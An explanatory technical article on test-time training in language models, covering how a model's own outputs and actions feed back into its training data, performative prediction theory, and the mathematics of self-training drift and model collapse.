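# Feedback loops that let a model's outputs shape its own test-time training data

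## How a model that learns during use comes to supply its own training data

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In most systems, the weights stay fixed after the developer releases the model, even as people use it. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "train then deploy".

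In test-time training, a model continues to update some of its weights during use, based on the input it is processing. This can help it learn the subject of a long document, or the layout of an unfamiliar task, while it works. But the model also produces words and actions, and when these affect what it processes next, the model helps determine its own training data.

### The update rule

Input arrives in chunks, typically of about a thousand tokens. After each chunk the system measures how badly the model predicted it and moves the weights a little way towards values that would have predicted it better:

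W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇ℓ(W(t); x(t))

Here x(t) is chunk number t, and W(t) is the adjustable weights when that chunk arrives. The loss ℓ(W(t); x(t)) is the model's average error over the chunk's tokens. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign means the weights move in the opposite direction. The learning rate η scales the step.

The loss is self-supervised: the correct answer to each prediction is the token that actually came next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 nats.

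Usually only a small part of the network changes in this way, and the rest stays fixed. Researchers call the part that changes the fast weights, a term with roots in the 1980s. A chunk can therefore influence later predictions through two channels, which *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) calls reading and writing. Reading is processing text without changing any weights, and writing is keeping the weight update learned from it.

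### One design in detail: TTT-E2E

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) introduces TTT-E2E, a method meant to process very long documents efficiently. It builds on the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which stacks blocks of two main parts. Attention layers gather information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) then transform the result for each token separately. Attention over the whole document takes more computation with every token added, so TTT-E2E limits it to a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens and relies on the fast weights to carry information from tokens outside that window.

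In use, the model processes a chunk of about 1,000 tokens with its current weights, then takes one gradient step on the average loss over that chunk before starting the next. The step changes only MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Attention, embedding and normalisation layers stay fixed because updating them made training unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned before release. The attention window must be at least as long as a chunk, because the weights don't incorporate anything from the current chunk until it ends.

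Ordinary training does not prepare a model for weight updates during use. Tandon and colleagues therefore replace it with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights, W(0), from which the later updates work well. They take a sequence from a fixed collection of web pages or books and run the chunk-by-chunk updates on it, as if it had just arrived in use. They record the loss on each chunk before the model trains on it, then adjust W(0) to reduce this loss, averaged over many sequences. This requires differentiating through the updates themselves, or taking "gradients of gradients". The updates within a sequence form the inner loop, and the search for W(0) forms the outer loop.

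The outer loop, which prepares the starting weights W(0), matters a good deal. In a toy comparison with all attention removed, test-time updates barely helped a model with conventionally trained starting weights, while a model with prepared weights came close to the performance of full attention. But the outer loop uses text that was fixed in advance, so it prepares W(0) only for updates on data that earlier updates could not have affected.

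At 3 billion parameters, the finished design predicted long books better than a transformer with full attention and processed a 128,000-token context 2.7 times faster. However, it is poor at exact recall, because the fast weights compress the earlier text and lose most of its details. It found a pass-key hidden in a text of that length 6% of the time, against 99% for full attention.

In-Place TTT, the method of Feng and colleagues, adapts an existing model, such as Qwen3-4B, rather than building a new architecture. It uses the last matrix of the model's MLP layers as the fast weights, after some further training. The target for these weights is made from the embeddings of upcoming tokens within the chunk, which ties the update to next-token prediction. Many earlier methods instead trained the fast weights to reconstruct the current token. Given a complete document, In-Place TTT can compute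 the updates for all chunks in parallel and add them up afterwards. This works only because the document already exists. If the model were writing the document, it would need the update from the first chunk before it could write the second.

### The equation that closes the loop

The update rule takes x(t) as given. For somebody who feeds a finished novel into the model, that is correct. It stops being correct once the model's behaviour affects what arrives, and then a second equation is needed:

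x(t) = G(W(t), s(t))

The symbol s(t) covers everything other than the fast weights that shapes the next chunk: the user's request, the text still in the attention window, the state of the website or workplace in which the model acts, and the random sampling of its words. G is whatever process turns all this into training text. Earlier outputs can remain in s(t), so the next chunk may depend on earlier weights as well as the current ones.

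Together the two equations form a closed loop. W(t) helps determine x(t), the update on x(t) produces W(t+1), and W(t+1) helps determine x(t+1). If G does not depend on the current weights or on anything the model did earlier, the chunks are outside data and the first equation describes ordinary learning from a stream. Many real cases will fall in between, with some text coming from elsewhere and some shaped by the model.

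The gradient in the update rule still treats x(t) as fixed. It captures how different weights would have changed the prediction of this chunk, but not how they might have changed the chunk itself. The loop requires only that the weights affect behaviour and that behaviour affects the next input, so the model need not aim to influence its data. This can happen in at least three ways.

### Text the model wrote

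The most direct way for a model to supply its own training data is to train on the text it writes, which requires no outside environment. When TTT-E2E writes a long answer, it takes a gradient step on its own words each time they fill a chunk, as it would with any other input, and then continues with the updated weights. Tandon and colleagues call this "self-training" and tested whether it does harm. They gave the model 8,000 tokens from a book, let it write 8,000 more, and had a separate model, Qwen-3-8B, score the result over 512 sequences. TTT-E2E scored better than full attention, and the twenty or so samples they read looked reasonable.

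This run covered only eight self-written chunks, though, and the paper calls its evaluation limited. Luo and colleagues let the same design continue for 105 chunks and found that keeping the updates made the model worse at predicting human-written text. They also point out that the training loss does not reveal this decline. A lower loss on x(t) shows that the update fits the chunk it came from, but when the model wrote that chunk, a good fit is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about text in general.

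### Observations that follow from the model's actions

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, issuing a command and receiving an observation before it chooses the next command. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, trained agents during their tasks, by default once every five steps. The fast weights were an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The researchers tried training on the agent's latest reasoning and command, the environment's latest reply, and a progress note that the base model wrote in a separate call.

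Training on the agent's own reasoning repeats the previous route. The environment's replies are a less obvious case, because the model doesn't write them, but its actions determine which replies it gets. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated household must put two bars of soap in a bin. They ran the task with and without test-time training, and the two runs were identical for eight steps. At the ninth, the agent without updates put the soap it was holding back on the countertop, and the simulator reported that the soap was there. The agent with updates walked to the bin, and the simulator reported that it had arrived. From then on, the two agents received different text. The agent without updates kept picking up and putting down soap until it reached the fifty-step limit, while the one with updates finished the task in fourteen steps.

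The pair was chosen as a success story, so it doesn't measure how often updates help, but it shows how a single action changes the data that follows. If the first agent had been training on the simulator's replies, its later training data would have been the same few sentences about soap and a countertop.

Tool calls work the same way. A test program prints the error message, but the programming agent chose to run that program on code it had just edited. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on software repair, using the progress note as the training text. The results of the agent's commands therefore affected the weights indirectly, through the note's summary of them.

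### Published output that comes back

On the longest route, the model's output leaves the system and changes the events that the model later learns from. Suppose a model publishes traffic forecasts and learns each evening from that day's traffic counts. If drivers avoid the roads it expects to be busy, the counts depend partly on the forecast. Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that change what they forecast, and Luo and colleagues describe the loop in a self-training language model as a "within-stream form" of performative prediction.

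A language model's outputs would probably reach its training data through the web. Researchers have studied the two links in this path separately. Druck and Smith (2026) examined the link from publication to retrieval in *RAG Collapse*. They asked GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video site Twitch were, giving it the same web pages as references each time. One streamer appeared in all ten answers and others in only a couple. They then had the model expand one of its answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked again. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had appeared in half the answers at the start now appeared in all of them, and another who had appeared often now appeared in none. Across 1,528 simulations with three model families, 79.6% ended in this sort of uniformity.

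These simulations leave out the new pages that other people would publish in the meantime, and some assume that the search tool finds the model's article. Even so, real conditions seem to be moving toward the simulated ones. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes search systems as drawing increasingly on AI-written pages.

No weights changed in those simulations. Retrieved text does change the weights in a method that Hardt and Sun introduced in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023). For each input, the system searches a large database for similar texts and trains on them before making its prediction. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*, using twenty retrieved texts per input and one gradient step on each. This roughly halved a small GPT-2 model's prediction error on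 computer code, measured in bits per byte.

Their database was a fixed corpus, so nothing the model wrote could get into it. A system that searched the live web and trained on what it found would have both links, and so should close the loop. This is an inference from the two teams' separate work, since neither team combined the links.

### How the loop differs from its neighbours

A frozen model with a long context window also responds to its own earlier output, because each token it writes enters the window and affects the next. Its weights stay the same, so the text's direct influence ends once it leaves the window. Luo and colleagues isolate the effect of weight updates by running a model under two policies, one that keeps the updates from generated text and one that discards them, with the generated text in attention both times. Whether a model receives text through its prompt or through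 weight updates can affect its performance even when the text is of the same kind. On the household tasks, Wang and colleagues gave one model progress notes in each of these ways. It succeeded on 49.3% of tasks with the notes in its prompt and 54.3% with the updates, compared with about 51% with neither.

Reinforcement learning is more closely related, since it also learns from data that the learner's actions produce, but it uses an explicit reward. *Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026), for instance, trains a policy that decides when a model should use test-time training. Its reward is the gain in the answer's score over the frozen model, minus a penalty for computation, so a wrong answer counts against the choices that led to it. The loss in the update rule includes no such measure of success. An agent that moves soap back and forth for forty steps produces very predictable text, and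 training on that text can lower the loss without any progress on the task.

Many papers also study training successive generations of models on synthetic data, where one model produces text, a new model trains on it, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle includes a separate retraining stage, unlike the closed loop, in which the model updates during use. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes live updates from signals that a system saves for later offline training. Between generations, a developer can filter the finished dataset or mix in other text, whereas in the closed loop the next update may come after only a thousand tokens.

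### What persists between sessions

Most current designs keep the fast weights only briefly. In the TTT-E2E experiments of Luo and colleagues, every sequence has its own set. In-Place TTT resets the weights to their pretrained values at each document boundary so that information doesn't leak from one document into another. Wang and colleagues give each agent episode its own adapter and reset it when the episode ends. Acikgoz and colleagues, in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025), call such updates "ephemeral". In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu write that test-time weight updates last for a session, while changes to the software around the model, such as its stored memory and tools, accumulate indefinitely.

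Resetting the model after each input is a design choice, and there are reasons not to do it. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work on robot control in which test-time training helped much more without the reset, which makes sense when each moment resembles the last. Lu and Kankanhalli take a middle course. They keep the base model frozen but save an adapter from each round of test-time training in a library, so the system can load it for a later query. What the model learned from one input can then shape its answer to another much later.

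Resetting the fast weights restores W(0) but does not change s(t). An article the model wrote yesterday is still on the web, and a file an agent edited stays edited. The model may train on either in a new session after the reset.

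## Theory: what happens when forecasts change the outcomes they are trained on

Sociologists and economists wrote about forecasts that change their own outcomes long before language models existed. Computer scientists have since built a mathematical theory on the idea. The theory gives conditions under which a closed loop settles down, and it helps predict how good the model will be once that happens. Most of the theory can be seen in the simplest case, in which a forecaster publishes a single number and learns from what happens next.

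### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it line up to withdraw their money, the growing queue alarms others, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The rumour was false when it began and became true because people acted on it. Merton writes of a "reign of error" because whoever started the rumour can now cite the failed bank as proof.

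A forecast can also defeat itself, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on a road can lead so many drivers to avoid it that the road stays clear.

If people react to forecasts, it may be impossible to publish a correct one. The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was futile for this kind of reason, according to the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023). Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon each published a reply in 1954. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after everyone has reacted to it, a correct public forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*, known as a fixed point.

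Simon considered an election in which a poll may draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the underdog. Suppose the forecast is a vote share between 0 and 100%, and the result changes smoothly as the forecast changes. The result must also lie between 0 and 100%, so a graph of the result against the forecast starts on or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, and ends on or below it. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true even though voters have read it. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to many variables at once.

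The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. To find it, the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Jordan (1980) narrowed the result in *On the predictability of economic events*, showing that when outcomes are uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

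Even a correct forecast may not be good to publish. In Merton's bank example, a forecast of either survival or collapse comes true if enough depositors believe it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that under a more modern, statistical notion of accuracy, it is always possible to efficiently compute accurate forecasts of social events, however the forecasts influence the data. The paper also shows that these forecasts are often undesirable.

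### Errors without an error signal

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling forecasts hide mistakes. Their example is a city whose police use software to predict where crime will be high. A faulty update makes the predictions essentially random, and nobody notices. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. With more officers there to see crime, they record more of it, and after a month the predictions look good. A second captain rotates officers through the predicted places without changing how many patrol them. Recorded crime there is ordinary, so this captain has a reason to look for a fault. A third captain sends officers away from the predicted places, and the predictions also fail.

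All three captains had the same worthless predictions, but only the first had no warning, even though checking predictions against outcomes is normally a sensible test. If the data scientists then train the software on that month's records, it will learn to predict crime wherever a random fault sent the police. King and Mertens note that a control group, in which nobody acts on the predictions, could expose the problem, but that practical decisions often can't wait for one.

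Test-time training changes a model's weights only in response to prediction error. If the model's influence makes its predictions come true, the weights stay roughly the same, regardless of what was wrong with the predictions initially.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives these loops a general mathematical form. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

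Let θ stand for the model's parameters. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that results when somebody deploys the model with parameters θ. The function D is the distribution map, and the learner usually doesn't know it. The model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

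A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that result from deploying it. Checking for optimality would require deploying every rival model and scoring each on the data that result. A developer can check for stability by scoring every rival on the data from the model in use, which are the only data the developer has.

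The natural way to look for a stable model is to keep retraining. In what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, deploys the model that best fits those data, and repeats the process.

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(t))

If the procedure returns the same model that went in, that model is stable.

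*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) includes a test case that has this form. A forecaster publishes a number θ, and the outcome z then has an average of 1 + bθ, where b is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is the squared error, (z − θ)². For any given data, this loss is lowest when the forecast equals the average outcome, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + bθ.

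Suppose b = 0.5 and the first forecast is 0. The outcome then averages 1, so the next forecast is 1. That raises the average to 1.5, and a forecast of 1.5 raises it to 1.75. The forecasts approach 2, the only forecast that equals the average outcome it produces. This is double the average outcome under a forecast of 0, yet the forecast matches the recorded outcomes on average.

### When retraining settles down, and why

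Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The constant ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point (strong convexity). The constant β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change (smoothness). In the example, γ and β both equal 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition reduces to b lying between −1 and 1.

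The proof compares two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradient of the average loss differs by at most βεd at any given setting of the parameters. The best-fitting model is where the gradient is zero. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, a change of βεd in the gradient can move that point by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were. If this factor is below 1, each round brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem they all converge to the same point. In the example the factor is one half, so the distance from 2 halves each round (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25).

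The guarantee no longer holds if any one of the conditions is dropped. Suppose the loss is yθ, which has no curvature in θ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative. If y equals 0.01θ, a learner that starts at 1 jumps to −1 and back forever, even though its influence on the data is tiny.

A sudden jump in the distribution map can remove the stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no forecast matches the outcome it produces. This is also why the 1954 argument needed the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance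 of graduating falls below a threshold. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

### Small steps and immediate deployment

Test-time training takes one gradient step and uses the new weights at once, rather than fully refitting the model each round. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this "greedy deploy" and prove that it converges to the stable model under the same condition, ε < γ/β. The average squared distance from the stable model shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates. This is the usual rate for data that don't react to the model.

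In the forecasting example, a gradient step moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the average outcome. The table compares full retraining with gradient steps of one fifth, always starting from a forecast of 0 and ignoring random variation.

| Influence b | Stable forecast | Full retraining | Steps of one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, … tends to 2 | 0.2, 0.38, 0.54, … tends to 2 |
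| −1.5 | 0.4 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, … diverges | 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, … tends to 0.4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, … diverges | 0.2, 0.42, 0.66, … diverges |

With b = −1.5, the forecast is strongly self-defeating. Full retraining overshoots 0.4 by more each time, but a learner that takes small steps avoids this growing overshoot. With b above 1, the outcome rises by more than the forecast does. Every forecast turns out too low, and correcting it pushes the outcome further away, so smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it.

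The theorem doesn't distinguish these two cases, because ε measures only the size of the influence, not its direction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe γ/β as a sharp threshold, meaning that some loops beyond it, though not necessarily all, fail to converge. In this example, small enough steps converge whenever b is less than 1, so the dangerous influence is the strongly self-fulfilling kind.

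Limiting the forecast would stop the third loop but leave the forecast too low. With a limit of 10, the forecast settles at 10 while the outcome averages 16. This counts as stable because no permitted forecast fits those outcomes better.

Outside data help more. If half the training data come from a source the forecaster can't influence, with an average of 1, the effective b falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and retraining converges to 4. That forecast is wrong for both sources, since the outside data average 1 and the influenced outcomes average 7, but it no longer diverges. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised such loops in generative models.

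Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy deployment with a "lazy" version that takes many gradient steps on one model's data before deploying the next. In their simulations, greedy deployment did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy deployment clearly outperformed greedy in a simulated credit-scoring task where they set the sensitivity to 100, far above the γ/β value of about 0.01. Test-time training is closer to greedy deployment because it uses its new weights on the very next chunk.

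Their 1/k guarantee also relies on steps that get smaller over time, whereas the update rule for test-time training, as usually written, keeps the learning rate η constant. Random variation in the data therefore keeps moving the weights indefinitely. Suppose the outcome in the example has a variance of 4 and each step moves the forecast a tenth of the way to the latest outcome. If the forecast had no influence on the outcome, it would eventually vary around its target with a standard deviation of about 0.46. With b = 0.5, this rises to about 0.64, because the feedback weakens the pull back towards the stable point and the same noise moves the forecast further from it.

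### The stable forecast need not have the lowest loss

So far the forecast has affected only the average outcome, and in that case the stable forecast is also performatively optimal. Now let b = 0.5 and let the outcome's variance be 4 − 0.2θ, for forecasts below 20. A higher forecast makes the outcome less variable. Retraining still leads to 2, because the best forecast for any given data is still their average. But the performative risk has two parts, the variance and the squared error of the average:

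PR(θ) = (4 − 0.2θ) + (1 − 0.5θ)²

At θ = 2 the second part is zero and the total is 3.6. The total is lowest at θ = 2.4, where it is 3.56. The outcome there averages 2.2, so the forecast is wrong by 0.2, but it also makes the outcome a little easier to predict, which lowers the total by more than the error raises it.

Each update treats the data as fixed (a stop-gradient), so retraining doesn't find 2.4. At θ = 2, the average update is zero. This doesn't establish whether any training method would lead a learner to 2.4.

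The same gap appears in a biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose the forecaster gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + θ, and the real chance then becomes 0.7 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast is about 72.2%, which matches the real chance. The lowest loss comes from forecasting 75%, which raises the real chance to only 72.5%.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the distance between the two solutions is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The solutions must therefore be close when the model's influence is weak, but when it is strong, the bound allows a stable model to perform poorly.

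### One stream of data in place of a population

The theory was developed for settings like a bank with many thousands of loan applicants. D(θ) describes how the whole population responds to a model, and the learner either sees this whole distribution or draws independent samples from it. A model in test-time training instead sees one stream of text, in which each chunk depends on the one before.

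What a model learns from its data stream may not hold in the wider population. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the sample it learns from, the population, or both. In their worst case, the predictions change the sample in ways that make them come true there, but change the population in ways that make them false. Self-generated text can produce a milder version of this problem, as when the training loss did not show the decline that Luo and colleagues measured.

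The learner's own choices also determine which outcomes it observes. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a lender that learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. They construct an example in which the population doesn't react to the model, yet retraining on approved applicants alone moves the model to one end of its permitted range, while retraining on all applicants would move it to the other. They propose assuming the worst plausible outcome for rejected applicants, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the true stable point. An agent in a simulated household has the same problem at every step, because the simulator describes only the result of the command the agent issued.

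Even measuring the influence is hard from inside such a stream. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a model always makes the same prediction for the same input, we can't use its records to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the input. Some randomness in the predictions can solve this if the predictions are recorded. Language models usually sample their words at random, which may provide the needed randomness, but the update rule doesn't use it.

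More recent work on reinforcement learning comes closer to the single-stream case. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee for learners that get only local feedback from the trajectories they follow. Some error remains however long they train, and a lower bound shows that this is unavoidable.

### Data that depend on the past

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model on two different days produces the same data. In the closed loop, however, the next chunk of data also depends on what the model did with earlier weights.

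Several groups have extended the theory this way. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a version by Brown and colleagues in which the new distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution. The goal is a "stable pair", a model and a distribution that reproduce each other. The guarantee again requires a strongly convex and smooth loss. In another version, the model updates after every sample, and each sample depends on the one before it. This is closer to how text arrives.

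Dependence on the past can also help retraining converge. Full retraining diverged with b = −1.5, but if the average outcome moves only halfway to its new value in each round, retraining gives 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and settles at 0.4. A slow environment has the same effect here as a small learning rate. With b = 1.5, retraining still diverges.

Farina and Perdomo drop every condition on how the data respond to the deployed models. For a learner that deploys a sequence of models, regret is the total extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight, measured on the same data. If the average regret per round tends to zero, a random choice among the deployed models is stable in the limit, even if the data depend on every earlier model.

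For example, suppose the forecaster that jumped between 0 and 1 instead averages all the outcomes so far, rather than using only the latest. Its forecasts go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach one half. There is still no stable forecast, because the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1. But over the whole run, no fixed forecast would have done much better on those outcomes.

Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once the influence exceeds the threshold, the task is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Random mixtures avoid this difficulty. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds stable mixtures with exponentially fewer deployments than earlier methods. The number of deployments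 is still roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a language model with millions of fast weights would need a great many.

This is reassuring about runaway loops, but less so about the quality of the model. Regret is measured only on the data that the run produced, so a model that steers its stream towards dull, predictable text and predicts it well can have very low regret. The guarantee also applies to a model drawn at random from all those in the run, whereas test-time training continues with the latest one.

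### Losses that are not convex

Farina and Perdomo's regret guarantees for gradient descent still require a convex loss, which has a single valley. They therefore don't cover neural networks, whose loss has many valleys as a function of the weights.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by looking at the network's predictions. Borrowers react to the decision they receive and have no idea what the weights are. So the three researchers let the data depend on the predictions alone, and require strong convexity only in the predictions, which squared error satisfies for any network. Retraining then converges if

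√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

Here M limits the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions, and C limits how rare the model's deployment can make any kind of input. The sensitivity ε is now measured with the chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure of distance. A real network can't represent every possible function, so the left-hand side doubles and the guarantee covers only a region around the stable predictor. This region shrinks as the network better approximates the ideal predictions.

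They tested this on a simulated lender with a small two-layer network. Applicants likely to be refused changed some of their details, and retraining converged in the settings where the theory guarantees it.

This result is hard to apply to a language model in use for two reasons. First, the theory assumes that each round fits the network fully to the new data, but test-time training takes only a single step. Second, the chi-squared divergence is infinite if one model leads to observations that are impossible under another. An agent that opens a different file may see text it would almost never have seen otherwise, and then C or ε would probably be too large for the condition to hold.

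*SPRINT* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with gradient steps on non-convex losses. Its method converges at a rate of 1/T after T steps, to a region whose size depends on ε² and ε⁴. It approaches points where the gradient on the model's own data is zero. This condition is weaker than stability, because the gradient is also zero at local minima that are not global minima.

None of these theorems covers a language model that takes constant-sized steps on a single stream of its own text. Most of them describe what happens after many updates, and test-time training often stops well before that. The system may reset the weights before a loop that would eventually diverge does much harm, or before one that would converge gets near its stable point.

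## Theory: what a model learns from its own output

When a model trains on its own text, a short calculation gives the average effect of a single update. If the model writes a token and then takes a gradient step on it, that token becomes more likely next time. Whether such steps reinforce, on average, what the model already tends to write depends on how the system picks tokens from the model's predictions.

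### The average update

Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to token x in some fixed context. The loss on x is −log p(x), so training on it changes the weights by η∇log p(x). If the system picks each token exactly as often as the model predicts, the average change is

η Σ p(x)∇log p(x) = η Σ ∇p(x) = η∇ Σ p(x) = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of log p(x) is the gradient of p(x) divided by p(x). The result is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

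Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and trains on each token it writes. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If we treat the logits as the adjustable weights and η is the learning rate, writing the first token raises its logit by 0.2η, and writing the second lowers the first token's logit by 0.8η. The rise is a quarter of the size of the fall but happens four times as often, so they cancel out on average.

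Many systems sample differently. With a temperature of T, the system picks tokens in proportion to p(x)^(1/T), so a temperature below one favours the likely tokens. Truncated sampling drops unlikely tokens altogether. In top-p sampling, for example, the system keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 95%. For all these cases, Luo and colleagues give the average change as

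ηT∇ log Σ p(x)^(1/T)

where the sum covers only the tokens that the sampler keeps. At temperature one with every token kept, the sum is 1 and the change is zero. If the sampler drops some tokens at temperature one, the sum is the total probability of the rest, and the average update raises it.

In the two-token example, the average change in the first token's logit is η times the gap between how often the system picks that token and the probability the model gives it. At temperature 0.5, the system squares the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 to get 0.64 and 0.04, so it picks the first token 0.64/0.68, or about 94%, of the time.

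| Sampling | How often the system picks the first token | Average change in its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94.1% | 0.141η |
| First token only | 100% | 0.2η |
| Temperature 2 | 66.7% | −0.133η |

At temperature 0.5, training pulls the model's probability for the first token from 80% towards 94.1%, but this target rises as the probability does. Once the probability reaches 90%, the system picks the first token 98.8% of the time. The pull fades only as the model approaches certainty. If the first token had started at 40%, training would have favoured the second token instead, so the outcome depends on which token was ahead at the start.

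*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves long-run versions of these results for a model that keeps retraining on a growing collection of its own outputs. At temperatures below one, the model usually ends up almost always producing the same output. At temperatures above one, some outputs may disappear and the rest become equally likely.

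### Drift without a push

At temperature one, individual updates are nonzero but average to zero. In the two-token example, each step raises the first token's logit by 0.2η or lowers it by 0.8η, with a standard deviation of 0.4η. Over many steps, the logit follows a random walk. With η = 0.1, a typical change over 100 steps (one standard deviation) would move the first token's probability from 0.8 to roughly 0.64 or 0.90, and nothing in the update pulls it back.

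This drift raises the model's average loss even though the average logit stays the same. Suppose people use the two tokens 80% and 20% of the time in this context. The model's loss on human text starts at 0.50 nats. It rises to 0.56 if the first token's probability falls to 0.64, and to 0.54 if the probability rises to 0.90.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes repeated training on a model's own samples as a random walk whose steps get smaller when each round uses more samples. An update averaged over a thousand tokens should therefore be less noisy than an update on one token.

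In some versions of the loop, the walk eventually stops permanently. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, considers a model that refits completely to a finite sample of its own outputs in every round. The probability of each output, averaged over all possible runs, never changes, but every run ends with the model producing only one output. If the two-token model refits to ten samples each round, the first round's sample has an 11% chance of not containing the second token. Once a token is missing from a round's sample, the model never writes it again. Eventually, 80% of runs produce only the first token and 20% produce only the second.

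A gradient step on a logit never reduces a probability to zero, so a model in test-time training could still recover. But a model that is nearly certain of one token rarely generates the other, so it rarely gets the update that would raise the other token's probability. The constant learning rate worsens the problem because it doesn't shrink the steps over time. In the process that Marchi and colleagues study, the steps shrink because each new sample is a smaller fraction of the growing dataset, and this can keep the total drift at temperature one finite.

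How much outside data helps depends on how the model samples. Borkar proves that any steady share of outside data, however small, prevents total collapse if the model samples from its full distribution at temperature 1. The model's average output then matches the outside source, with extra noise. Marchi and colleagues find that a small share isn't enough at other temperatures. In the two-token example at temperature 0.5, if one update in ten uses outside text in which the first token appears 80% of the time, the average update is zero when the model gives that token a probability of about 0.98. If half the updates use outside text, that probability is still about 0.89.

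### Where the calculation stops applying

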